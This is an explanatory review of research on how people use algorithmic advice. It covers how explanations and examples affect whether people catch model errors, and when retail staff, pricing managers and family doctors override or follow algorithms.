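Half the participants judged whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, using nine features such as age, occupation and weekly hours. The other half read online biographies and chose whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same 16 in a new order with a model's prediction. For eight of the cases, they also saw a LIME feature attribution, shown as bars in the income task and as coloured words in the biographies. For the other eight, they saw an *example-based explanation*, which consisted of the two most similar cases in the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer.

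On new cases, the income model is right 81% of the time and the biography model 75%. The researchers wanted more errors to study, so they chose cases in which the model was right exactly 10 times out of 16, or 62.5%. The participants' average accuracy was:

| | Alone | With feature attributions | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

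With examples, people did better than they had alone and better than the model, a result not found in many earlier studies that looked for it. With attributions, they did about as well as the model. The sample is small, and Chen and colleagues call these figures exploratory.

Unlike the lending experiment, the study also had no group that saw predictions without any explanation. It can only compare attributions with examples, and both with no advice, so it cannot show that attributions made people follow wrong advice more often than predictions alone would have.

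### Three routes from a belief to an override

Chen and colleagues use "intuition" to mean any belief or rule of thumb that a person brings to a decision. They found three kinds in the transcripts, each of which could lead to an override.

Some intuitions were about the outcome. One participant believed that truck drivers who haul private goods earn a lot because the job is tough, and so ignored a prediction to the contrary. The participant did not need an explanation to notice this output conflict. People with weaker views behaved differently. One who knew little about an occupation studied the attribution for a long time, found that it "doesn't seem unbelievable", and followed the model.

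Participants also had intuitions about features, and they overrode the model when they saw something wrong in its explanation. One who read about an "adjunct clinical lecturer" noticed that the model had picked up "university" but not "adjunct", and took this as a sign that the person was not a professor. Examples let participants compare biographies instead. One participant correctly rejected the prediction "teacher" because the biography mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, as did both of the similar biographies, which belonged to professors.

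The remaining intuitions were about the limits of AI. One participant distrusted a prediction because the model's predictions for the two similar people were "completely off from the actual income". Others discounted predictions when the attribution gave gender a lot of weight, or when a biography had an unusual format that they thought the model would handle badly.

Participants often combined these routes, and any of them could lead to a wrong override. Explanations also changed some participants' beliefs. One participant first thought someone was a psychologist, then learned from a similar biography that an organisation in the text had to do with teaching, and switched to "teacher".

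### Why examples worked better

Chen and colleagues report how often participants ended up right, depending on whether their first answer and the model's prediction were right. Added up over both tasks, the results are:

| Right before the advice | Right at the end, with attributions | Right at the end, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Participant and model | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |
| Only the model | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |
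| Only the participant | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Neither | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |
| All cases | 130 of 208 | 148 of 208 |

When the model was right, participants ended up right in 114 of 130 cases with either kind of explanation. The whole difference comes from cases in which the model was wrong, where participants were right in 34 of 78 with examples but only 16 of 78 with attributions.

The transcripts help explain the losses with attributions. In 18 cases, participants had the right answer when they worked alone but later followed a wrong prediction. In eight of these, they admitted that they had little idea of the answer. In six, they agreed with at least part of the explanation. In the other four, they noticed a feature conflict but followed the prediction anyway. They disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless.

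In six cases, participants made the opposite mistake and abandoned a correct answer that the model shared, mostly because they disliked a small detail of the attribution, such as the exact weight of a feature. People may know that occupation matters for income without knowing how much weight it should have. To use the example-based explanations, they only had to judge whether two people were alike.

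Attributions also distracted participants from the case. One complained that the coloured words made them "think less", and another scanned the pink and blue words instead of reading the biography. The examples were separate from the case, so participants could form a view before looking at them.

But the examples probably helped most by sometimes revealing the model's mistakes. In 23 of the 78 cases where the model was wrong, it had also misjudged both examples. This never happened when the model was right. Participants noticed the warning and ended up right in 20 of the 23 cases, compared with 15 when they had worked alone.

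In the other 55 cases with a wrong prediction, the examples did little to protect participants from the error. Participants on their own had been right in 23 of these cases (42%), but with the model they were right in only 14 (25%). With attributions, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 40% to 21%.

In the income task, people could use the warning without any beliefs about income. Someone who followed the model unless it had misjudged both examples would have been right in 78 of 104 cases, while the participants were right in 74. Beliefs mattered more in the biography task, because a person who rejected "teacher" still had to choose among four other professions.

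This account also fits an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, who found no evidence that examples improved decisions more than attributions did. They used only examples that the model predicted correctly, so participants could not see any mistakes. Examples taken from the training data would also give no warning if the model had memorised that data, because it would predict all of them correctly.

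Well-chosen examples can also help people recognize wrong predictions. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) tested a method that picks examples by the features that matter for the predicted category, rather than by overall similarity. Non-experts gave wrong predictions an average correctness rating of 2.49 with this method and 2.83 with ordinary examples. Their ratings of correct predictions hardly differed (4.33 and 4.35).

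Several of Chen and colleagues' participants asked for displays that highlight how a case differs from the examples. *Comparables XAI* (2026) proposes something similar, based on how property valuers find comparable homes and adjust the prices for the differences.

### If the model made fewer mistakes

The participants beat a model that was wrong in 37.5% of the selected cases, about twice the income model's normal error rate. Suppose instead that the models make errors as often as they do on new cases, while people remain as accurate on right and wrong predictions as they were in the study. Average accuracy would then be:

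| | Alone | With attributions | With examples | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 67% | 73% | 81% | 81% |
| Biographies | 63% | 73% | 76% | 75% |

Examples would still be better than attributions, but people who used them would only match the model. The calculation is rough, because people might behave differently with a model that made fewer mistakes, but it shows that the result depends heavily on how many errors the researchers included.

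The value of disagreement also depends on the model's error rate. In the income task, participants' first answers differed from the model's predictions in 67 cases, and the participants were right in 32 of them (48%). At the model's normal error rate, they would be right in only about 27% of such disagreements. A conflict with this model would then be a good reason to re-examine the case, but not to override the model without further evidence.

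### When a belief catches an error

A belief can catch a model's error only if the person doesn't make the same error. This was often a problem in the income task, where participants working alone gave the same wrong answer as the model in 46 of the 78 cases it got wrong. Chen and colleagues also found that people whose own answers agreed more with the model tended to be less accurate when given attributions (correlations of −0.34 and −0.41 in the two tasks). This relation was weak or absent when they were given examples.

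The belief also has to be firm enough to survive a plausible explanation, as it was for the participant who knew about truck drivers, and it has to concern something that could change the answer. An objection to the length of one bar usually doesn't qualify, because the prediction might be the same with a slightly longer bar.

Even a firm and relevant belief may be wrong, so it is most useful alongside evidence that the model is unreliable in the case at hand. When participants saw that the model had misjudged both examples, they became more confident in their own view if it differed from the prediction and reconsidered it if it matched. Reconsidering explains how they could reach the right answer even when the model and their own first view were both wrong.

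Chen and colleagues suggest that examples are especially useful for people who know little about the task and so have few beliefs to check a prediction against. The five participants who did worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. But people selected for low scores tend to score higher the next time anyway, and these five would have reached 62.5% by always following the model.

Participants were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. Eleven preferred attributions, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred attributions had been more accurate with examples.

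### A small flat with three bathrooms

People who have to think aloud probably pay more attention than usual. In the online study *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants did not have to think aloud, and they often spent very little time on the explanations. Large experiments on ordinary users are therefore a useful complement to think-aloud studies. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran four such experiments, with 3,800 people in total, to test whether a transparent model helps people notice its mistakes.

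In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of flats in New York. Everyone saw the same eight features of each flat. Four groups also saw predictions from a linear model that used either two or all eight of the features, and two of these groups saw the model's coefficients as well. A fifth group had no model. The researchers constrained the two models to give the same prices for nearly all the flats.

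Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what it would be. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. They therefore understood the model best, but they did not follow it significantly more closely than the other groups did. On ordinary flats, all four groups were more accurate than people without a model and less accurate than the model.

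The last flat was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was much too high. Participants who saw the coefficients gave estimates closer to the inflated price than those who could not see how the model worked. They did so even though they could see the cause of the mistake, and few people would expect a third bathroom in such a small flat to add that much. A second experiment with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States had the same result.

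Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. The numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the strange layout, and people who had just worked out the model's price correctly may have stayed too close to it when giving their own.

The later experiments support this. In the third, 1,000 people priced all the flats before they saw the model, and their first estimate stayed on the screen when they gave a final one. The coefficients then no longer made people worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth, 800 people did not have to guess the model's price, and half of them saw a message that pointed out unusual flats. For the flat with three bathrooms, the average estimates were:

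| | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients visible | $1.43 million | $1.27 million |
| Coefficients hidden | $1.32 million | $1.27 million |

The message added no information about the flat, whose features were already on the screen. Participants knew enough to correct the price, but many needed a prompt to use that knowledge.

Chen and colleagues' participants also made a judgement before they saw the model, but this did not protect them in the same way. When they saw the cases again, they often did not recognise them or could not remember their answers. Recording a first judgement may therefore work better if people can still see it when they make the final decision.

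Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured price estimates, guesses about the model and confidence, but not beliefs about features, so we cannot tell whether participants accepted the $350,000 per bathroom or failed to consider it. The eight-feature model may have caused another conflict, because its coefficient for the total number of rooms was negative. The negative sign came from correlations with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but the researchers note that it might have looked like a mistake. People who saw this model's coefficients followed its predictions least closely, although the amount of information on the screen could also explain that.

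### Good grades that counted against applicants

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, tested whether explanations help people notice wrong outputs by making those outputs seem more unexpected. Their 218 participants, about 40% of whom had experience as recruiters, read the CVs of six applicants for an office job and rated how suitable each was from 0 to 100%. They also saw an algorithm's score for each applicant. For three applicants, the score matched the correct answer, defined as the average judgement of six graduate students in a pilot study. For the other three, it was 40% too low.

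Half the participants also saw bars for five features, such as work experience and final grade. Where a score was wrong, the researchers had also lowered the bars, so the bars contradicted the CV. For example, one applicant had an above-average final grade and spoke fluent English, but the bars for both were negative. Participants who compared the bars with the CV should have noticed that something was wrong.

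Participants noticed that the wrong scores were odd. They rated these scores 3.36 out of 5 for unexpectedness, compared with 2.74 for accurate scores, and their own ratings differed from the algorithm's by 27 points when its score was wrong and 15 when it was accurate. But explanations did not make wrong scores seem more unexpected. Participants who saw explanations even stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who did not, while explanations made no clear difference for accurate scores. Participants with explanations also felt that they understood the algorithm better.

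Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of an explanation can be convincing. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives some support for this. It reanalyzes an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts with a model's help, and finds that even highlights on random words improved their decisions. Such highlights contain no useful information about the text, so they probably worked by making people follow the model more.

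In the hiring experiment, unexpectedness statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.3 points by which people moved further from wrong scores. This does not show that surprise caused the larger corrections, because participants reported how unexpected the score was after giving their own rating, and someone who has just rated an applicant 40 points above the algorithm is likely to call its score unexpected. The question also concerned only the score, so the study measured output conflicts. Nobody asked participants how much they thought grades or English skills should count, even though the false bars were designed to clash with such beliefs.

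### Car prices and a model that was wrong half the time

In an online experiment, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw SHAP explanations with the model's recommendations. The model was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of the input data so that half of its recommendations were wrong. Participants got no feedback.

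On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the advice left them with about 0.4 fewer correct answers each. Matschak and colleagues found that explanations made the model seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with making harmful switches more often. With these attitudes held constant, people who found the model more transparent made fewer harmful switches.

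The researchers conclude that explanations can encourage people to follow wrong advice. But they randomly assigned only the explanations, not the feeling of transparency or the trust. The correlation between seeing explanations and harmful switches was only 0.105, and for helpful switches 0.039. With 200 people, a correlation below about 0.14 could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives good evidence that people who trust a bad model make more mistakes, but little evidence that the explanations themselves caused many of those mistakes.

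*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) also found no clear effect of feature importance scores on reliance. In its house-price task, people who saw the scores were about as likely to leave the estimate to the model as people who saw no explanation.

Matschak and colleagues recorded switches and attitudes, but not what participants believed about the features of cars. A participant who kept a correct answer may have spotted a false SHAP value, or ignored the explanation and trusted their first impression. Chen and colleagues could often tell such cases apart because they heard participants' reasons, but had only 26 participants.

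Explanations do not always make errors harder to catch. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) included questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. On these, people agreed with correct answers most often and rejected wrong ones most successfully when they saw written explanations from a language model. This may be because they could check a written argument against the question, which contains all the information needed, whereas a bar on a chart gives no argument to check.

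## Retail staff who overruled the algorithm they could understand

Some models are simple enough that users can repeat the calculation themselves and don't need bars, coloured words or similar cases to explain it. Staff at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman, received advice from a model of this kind and from one they could not understand. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, found that the staff overruled the simple model more often and made worse decisions with it.

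### Two ways to stock a shop

The employees, called allocators, decide how many units of each product to send to each store. A store that gets too few loses sales, and one that gets too many holds stock that might have sold elsewhere. The simple model was a weighted average of sales in the previous three weeks. The other, a machine-learning model, looked for patterns in 16 weeks of sales and accounted for promotions and holidays.

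Each model gave advice on half of the decisions. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that both made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgements. The allocators accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often. Stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer units and earned less revenue with the three-week average. DeStefano and colleagues say the two models performed about equally well, so they attribute the worse results to the overrides.

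The researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees to find out why the allocators behaved this way. Ten of the employees made the stock decisions, two were managers and two had developed the algorithm.

### From a surprising number to an override

The interviews led the researchers to the idea of *overconfident troubleshooting*, in which people reject an interpretable algorithm's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand a complex process.

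A made-up example shows the steps. The model gives weights of 20%, 30% and 50% to the last three weeks, with the most recent week counting most. A store sold 3 handbags, then 4, then 12:

forecast = 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 7.8

The model therefore recommends sending 8 bags, but the allocator had expected to send about 4. Because the formula is visible, the allocator soon finds that last week's 12 bags account for 6 of the 7.8. To explain the 12, the allocator supposes that a tour group came through and that last week would otherwise have looked like the week before. The allocator replaces the 12 with a 4, gets a forecast of 3.8, and sends 4 bags.

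The output conflict has become a feature conflict over how much last week's sales should count. The allocator's arithmetic is correct, but the tour-group explanation is weak because the sales figures would look the same if the bag had become popular. If nine customers want it next week, the store will lose five sales instead of one. Brown reports that allocators often made up stories like this to connect the model's inputs with its output, and then overruled the model.

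The machine-learning model's recommendations also surprised the allocators, but they could not work out how it had reached them. Because 16 weeks of sales, promotions and holidays all affected the result, the allocators could not trace a surprising recommendation to a single number and had no obvious way to start explaining it.

### Colleagues who helped to build the model

DeStefano and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance of the machine-learning model's recommendations to a combination of two factors: the model was hard to question, and the allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. The researchers call this involvement of colleagues *social proofing the algorithm*. People who are unsure what to do often follow others who seem to know more, and the allocators trusted colleagues who shared their knowledge and experience.

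The colleagues' approval is useful evidence that an individual allocator lacks if they compared the model's recommendations with later sales. But if they only attended meetings about the model, their approval is weak evidence of its accuracy and could make people accept a bad model just as readily. The evidence for this explanation also comes from interviews, and people do not always know why they followed advice.

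### Whether interpretability made the difference

The two models differed in more than interpretability. One used a longer sales history and more kinds of information, and colleagues had helped build it. Any of these differences could have affected how often the allocators accepted its recommendations.

An allocator who knows that a promotion starts on Monday has a good reason to override a three-week average that ignores promotions, but not a model that already includes them. We would therefore expect allocators to override the simple model more often even if they had understood both models equally well.

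But if most overrides had been corrections of this kind, they should have improved the results. Sales were lower, which suggests that bad overrides outweighed any useful ones. This fits overconfident troubleshooting, but it does not show that the visible formula caused the bad overrides.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by showing some people a model's coefficients and hiding them from others who used the same model. The model's price for the flat with three bathrooms was too high, and people who saw the coefficients corrected it less than people who did not. So a visible formula does not always lead to more overrides. It may do so mainly among people who, like professional allocators, know enough about the subject to invent a convincing story.

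Tapestry could test this by giving all allocators the same model and showing its workings to only half of them. Within each half, it could tell some allocators, but not others, that colleagues had helped to build the model. This would separate the effect of seeing the workings from the effect of knowing that colleagues were involved.

### When Zalando blocked overrides

The Tapestry study compares two models, but a company also has to decide whether to allow overrides at all. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, tested this by blocking some overrides at random.

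Each week, Zalando's algorithm forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 levels of discount. It then chooses a discount between 0 and 70% that should maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who specialise in a range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace this discount with a larger one. During the study, their overrides affected about 7% of prices and 15% of revenue.

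These managers follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it shows up in the sales data. But they set one discount for all countries, while the algorithm sets a separate one for each. A discount that suits one country may be far too large in another.

The first experiment covered nearly 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk to the business, the researchers included only the half of the overrides that looked worst. They ranked the overrides by using the company's forecasts to compare the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. For 15 days, they blocked the overrides for randomly chosen groups of similar products, without telling the category managers. Prices rose by about a third and sales fell by 65%, but profit rose by 237%.

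Such a large increase is possible when margins are thin. For example, a jacket might cost the company 48 euros to buy and deliver. Selling 100 jackets at the manager's price of 50 euros would make a profit of 200 euros, while selling only 35 at the algorithm's price of 68 euros would make 700 euros. Percentages can be misleading when the starting profit is this small. When the researchers split the products into two groups by the predicted quality of the overrides, one group would have lost money with the managers' discounts.

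The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. This time the researchers blocked all overrides, good or bad, for the randomly chosen products. Among products that would otherwise have had an override, blocking had these effects:

| Overrides blocked | Revenue | Profit | Standard error of the profit figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −38% | −13% | 9 points |
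| Half with the worse forecast | −21% | +11% | 10 points |
| Half with the better forecast | −51% | −32% | 11 points |

The first two effects on profit could be due to chance, but the third is much less likely to be. Blocking the managers' overrides cost the company about a third of its profit on the products where the forecasts favoured the managers most.

The half with the worse forecast corresponds to the overrides in the first experiment, yet blocking overrides in that half raised profit by only 11%, compared with 237% in the first experiment. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the sample was too small to detect an effect. A small sample may explain why the result is not statistically significant, but an estimate of 11% with a standard error of 10 points is incompatible with an effect near 237%. The managers' discounts were smaller in the second experiment, where blocking them raised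 prices by only about 15%, so they probably did less damage. The harm from bad overrides seems to vary a lot between periods, so one experiment is a poor guide to its size.

Both experiments were also too short to show what happened to unsold stock. A manager who cuts the price of winter coats in February may give up profit that week to avoid a larger loss in April.

### Profitable overrides that need no secret knowledge

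The ranking used only the company's own forecasts, so an override ranked highly when those forecasts already favoured the manager's price. The ranking therefore does not show that the profitable overrides came from the managers' knowledge of fashion.

The algorithm had not chosen that price partly because it works within safety limits, such as a maximum week-to-week price change. These limits prevent expensive mistakes when a forecast is wrong, but they also rule out some good prices. Category managers can exceed the limits, and Huelden and colleagues think this explains much of the difference between good and bad overrides. If they are right, managers may contribute by judging when an exception is safe, whether or not they have new information about demand.

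The ranking also tends to undervalue an override when the manager knows about a trend that the forecasts miss. A company that blocks every low-ranked override will therefore probably lose some of its most informative ones. The experiments show that blocking low-ranked overrides is sometimes profitable on average, but a few of those overrides could still be excellent.

Category managers interviewed at Zalando sometimes distrusted the algorithm because they could not see how it worked, which may be another motive for overriding it. This and the Tapestry result can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because people may override a model they understand when they think they have spotted a mistake, and may also override an opaque one when they cannot tell why it made a recommendation. Zalando's managers worked with only one algorithm, so the experiments cannot show whether they would have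 overridden a clearer one less often.

### New car parts and old ones

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested what happened when merchants at a car parts retailer could overrule a data-driven tool. Overall, the overrides significantly reduced profit, but their value depended on how long a product had been on sale. Merchants did better than the tool for products in the growth stage and worse for mature and declining products.

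One plausible reason is that the tool has little history to learn from when a part is new. If a part's monthly sales typically vary by 20 units around a steady average, the tool's estimate of that average is typically off by 20/√4 = 10 units after 4 months, and by 2 units after 100 months. A merchant who knows the car trade might be off by 5 units at either stage, which would beat the tool early on but not later. If demand is growing, the merchant has a further advantage because past sales understate future demand.

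Even in the mature stage, this merchant's estimate has some value. If the two errors are independent, the most accurate combination weights each estimate by the other's squared error:

| | Typical error of the tool | Best weight on the merchant |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 months | 10 | 10² / (10² + 5²) = 80% |
| After 100 months | 2 | 2² / (2² + 5²) = 14% |

An override gives the merchant's judgment a weight of 100%, whether the part is new or old. That is close to the best weight for a new part but far too high for an old one.

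### The old rule at Zara

Private information cannot explain many of the cases in which managers at the fashion chain Zara overrode a pricing tool. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines these overrides over seven clearance sales. The tool recommended new prices each week to maximise revenue, and in a 2008 pilot it increased clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers could override it, but their bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow it willingly.

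In the winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries where a franchise ran them. These figures may overstate reliance on the tool, because a manager might have chosen the same price without it. Most overrides made products cheaper. The tool recommended a median price cut of zero, while managers chose a median cut of about 20%.

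Before the tool existed, managers divided the remaining stock of a product by its current rate of sales to estimate when it would run out. If that date fell after the end of the sale, they cut the price. This rule clears the shelves but does not maximise revenue. For example, if a shop can sell 70 of its 100 shirts at 20 euros or all 100 at 12 euros, it takes in 1,400 euros at the higher price and 1,200 at the lower one. The shop earns more at the higher price even if the 30 unsold shirts are then worth nothing.

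The managers seem to have kept following the old rule. In countries with Zara-owned stores, each extra week that the stock would last was associated with a 2.3% higher probability of an override and with overrides that were 10.8% larger. The tool already had the stock and sales figures, so a manager who overrode it because of them was applying a different belief about how much leftover stock should affect the price, without adding information.

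Workload also affected whether managers followed the tool. Managers had long merged groups of products at the same price to have fewer prices to set. When they had more prices to set, managers of Zara-owned stores overrode the tool more often, while franchise managers showed a weak tendency to follow it more. Managers may therefore have made some of the overrides to save work rather than because they disagreed about prices.

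Zara then changed the tool's display twice. It first added the revenue figure that the tool was maximising, so that managers could see the results of their decisions. This had no significant effect on how often they followed the recommendations. A manager who learns that a group of shirts earned 40,000 euros cannot tell whether that is good or bad without something to compare it with. The second change added a reference point, and franchise managers then followed the tool 9.5 percentage points more often than before the two changes. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that the changes also increased revenue.

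IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) adds that managers who more often overrode the tool earned less revenue. This correlation does not prove that the overrides reduced revenue, since managers may also override more when sales are already poor. The pilot is better evidence that the tool's prices were worth following.

Colleagues may also have influenced Zara's managers. Those responsible for Zara-owned stores all worked at the Spanish headquarters, where they could see how others used the tool, while franchise managers made their decisions separately. This could help explain why the headquarters managers followed the tool more often, although Zara also required them to use it, while franchises could ignore it.

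### Separating knowledge from mistaken belief

An allocator who knows that roadworks will close the street outside a store has private information, like the Swedish caseworkers who knew that someone was about to start a job. An allocator who thinks that last week's sales should count for less is more like the Portuguese counsellors who disagreed with the model about how much a feature should count. This allocator needs evidence about the feature's effect, which familiarity with the store may not provide.

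Companies can ask people to record their reasons, but the imagined tour group would look as plausible on a form as a real one. It would help to ask how people know, because a city council notice about roadworks is much easier to check than a guess about tourists.

Companies can also compare people's adjustments with the errors the model would have made. Suppose allocators add 10 units to the forecast for certain products, and demand exceeds the forecast by 4 units on average. The allocators were right that the forecast was too low, but they sent 6 units too many, whereas the model would have sent 4 too few. If a surplus unit costs as much as a missing one, the override made the result worse. The company would do best to keep asking the allocators for adjustments and apply 40% of each.

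This comparison requires an estimate of demand, which sales figures understate when a store runs out of stock. Prices add a further difficulty because the manager's price changes how much people buy. The company cannot see how the product would have sold at the algorithm's price unless it sometimes keeps that price, as Zalando did when it blocked overrides at random.

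## Family doctors whose risk estimates differed from the algorithm's

A person estimating a quantity can move part of the way towards an algorithm's advice instead of accepting or replacing it. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) measured how far British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) moved their cancer risk estimates when an algorithm's estimate differed.

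The 157 GPs read descriptions of 20 invented patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. For each patient, they estimated how many out of 100 such patients would have the cancer, gave a range around this figure, and rated how likely they were to refer the patient urgently to a specialist. They then saw the algorithm's estimate next to their own and entered their answers again, whether or not they had changed their minds.

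The algorithm was QCancer, a risk calculator that some British GP surgeries have in their software. It uses features such as age, smoking, weight loss and rectal bleeding, but the GPs saw only its final number. They could therefore tell that its estimate differed from theirs, but not which features caused the difference.

### How far the doctors moved

For each answer, Pálfi and colleagues calculated the weight on advice, which is the share of the distance between the GP's first estimate and the algorithm's that the GP moved. A GP who says 20 in 100, sees the algorithm's 4 and settles on 8 has moved 12 of the 16 points, a weight of 0.75. A GP who goes from 6 to 5 after seeing the same 4 has a weight of 0.5. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, which happened in 7% of answers, because there is no distance to divide by. The researchers counted a move past the advice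 as 1 and a move away from it as 0.

The average weight was 0.54, which is high for this kind of research. In the first experiments to use the measure (Harvey and Fischer, 1997), people mostly gave other people's advice a weight between 0.2 and 0.3. Later studies of algorithmic advice found weights from about 0.15 to almost 0.5.

However, few of the GPs' answers were close to the average, and only 12% of the weights were between 0.4 and 0.6. The GPs ignored the algorithm completely in 29% of cases and adopted its number exactly in 27%.

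Pálfi and colleagues think the best weight on QCancer's estimate would have been close to 1. Averaging is ideal when two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, but QCancer draws on the records of 2.5 million patients. The descriptions also gave the GPs almost no relevant information that QCancer did not use. In a real consultation, a GP might notice that a patient looks much more ill than last month, and a weight of 1 would leave that observation out of the final estimate.

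### Whether larger gaps reduced the algorithm's influence

*Advice distance* is the gap between a person's first estimate and the advice. Several early studies found that people gave advice less weight when it was further from their own view. One explanation is that they dismiss distant advice as unreasonable, in which case very distant advice should move their estimates by fewer points than moderately distant advice. Another is that they move further as the gap grows, but each extra point of distance adds a little less movement.

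The GPs' answers fitted the second pattern. Apart from a constant and a small term for whether the GP had read about the algorithm, the researchers' formula was:

points moved = 0.78 × gap − 0.002 × gap²

When the gap between the doctor's estimate and the algorithm's was near zero, each extra point of gap moved the final estimate by another 0.78 points. At a gap of 50, each extra point still added 0.58. The shift would start to shrink only at a gap of 195, but two percentages can't differ by more than 100 points.

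GPs seem to have given the algorithm somewhat more weight when the gap was large. The average gap was 16.5 points and the average move was 10.2, or 62% of the distance. The average weight, which counts every answer equally, was only 0.54, so answers with large gaps must have raised the 62% figure. One likely reason is that a GP who estimates 5 and then sees the algorithm's 4 has little reason to change the answer, and an unchanged answer counts as a weight of zero.

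Large gaps also did little to reduce the GPs' confidence. Their ranges narrowed on average from 18.5 to 16.0 points after they saw the algorithm's estimate. The ranges narrowed less when the gap was larger, but the researchers' model predicts no loss of confidence until the gap reaches 56 points.

These results differ from what GPs have said about themselves. In an earlier study, 15 GPs used QCancer in consultations with actors, and the experienced ones said they ignored it when it conflicted with their own judgement. That study did not measure whether they did.

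### From a new risk estimate to a referral

The GPs revised their risk estimates much more readily than their decisions. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, analysed the referral ratings from the same experiment. GPs changed their rating on the five-point scale in 26% of cases but switched between referring and not referring in only 3%.

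British guidelines are based on a 3% risk of cancer, above which a patient should get an urgent referral. If QCancer's figure is taken as the true risk, the share of ratings that were appropriate by this standard rose from 63% to 68%. The patients were invented, so these percentages measure agreement with QCancer and the guidelines, not the number of cancers found.

The odds that a GP would change the referral rating were about three times as high when the GP's first risk estimate had been below the algorithm's as when it had been above. One GP wrote that a low figure "doesn't really influence" the answer but that a high one does. Giving more weight to high figures can be sensible caution, since missing a cancer is usually worse than making an unnecessary referral.

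A GP can also accept a much lower risk estimate and still have good reason to refer. In the cases where GPs became less inclined to refer, their average estimate fell from 22.6% to 7.6% after the algorithm gave an average of 3.5%. All three figures are above the referral threshold. Few of the GPs seem to have known the threshold, but anyone who thinks a 5% risk justifies a referral would refer at both 22.6% and 7.6%.

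A follow-up with 200 other GPs supports this distinction between risk and values. In *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) asked the GPs to rate risk in words, from negligible to high. After seeing QCancer's number, GPs kept the same risk category 65% of the time and the same referral rating 75% of the time. The best predictor of their referrals was how much they thought referral benefits patients, and the algorithm did not significantly weaken this link. The risk categories hide small revisions, because a GP who lowers an estimate from 40% to 25% may call both risks high.

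GPs in the 2022 experiment may also have learned about features from seeing the algorithm's estimates alone. They judged the patients in two sessions at least a day apart, and their initial estimates differed from QCancer's by an average of 17.3 points in the first session and 15.7 in the second. Some commented that they had learned how much particular symptoms matter. The estate agents in Bauer and colleagues' experiment learned almost nothing about features from predictions alone, but they saw only eight predictions. The GPs' improvement was small, though, and because every GP saw the algorithm's estimates, the experiment can't rule out that some of it came from practice at giving percentages.

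### Psychologists who preferred advice that matched their own

Other professionals reacted more strongly to disagreement. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and trained psychology students patient descriptions with assessments and triage advice from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the advice more when it matched their own diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were especially sceptical of advice that did not match. *'Just like I thought'* reports an experiment with a mock crime prediction system in which Dutch police officers also preferred advice that agreed with their professional intuition.

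Bashkirova and Krpan interpret their result as confirmation bias, but the difference in acceptance is weak evidence for this. Accepting advice that matches your own diagnosis requires no change of mind, so even an unbiased psychologist would do it more often. The GP study avoids this problem by excluding estimates that exactly matched the algorithm's and measuring how far GPs changed the rest.

The difference in trust is more informative, but it does not contradict the GP results. Pálfi and colleagues did not ask GPs how much they trusted each estimate. A GP could have trusted the algorithm less after seeing a large gap and still have revised their own estimate substantially, since someone who moves 60% of the way across a 40-point gap treats the advice as valuable but imperfect.

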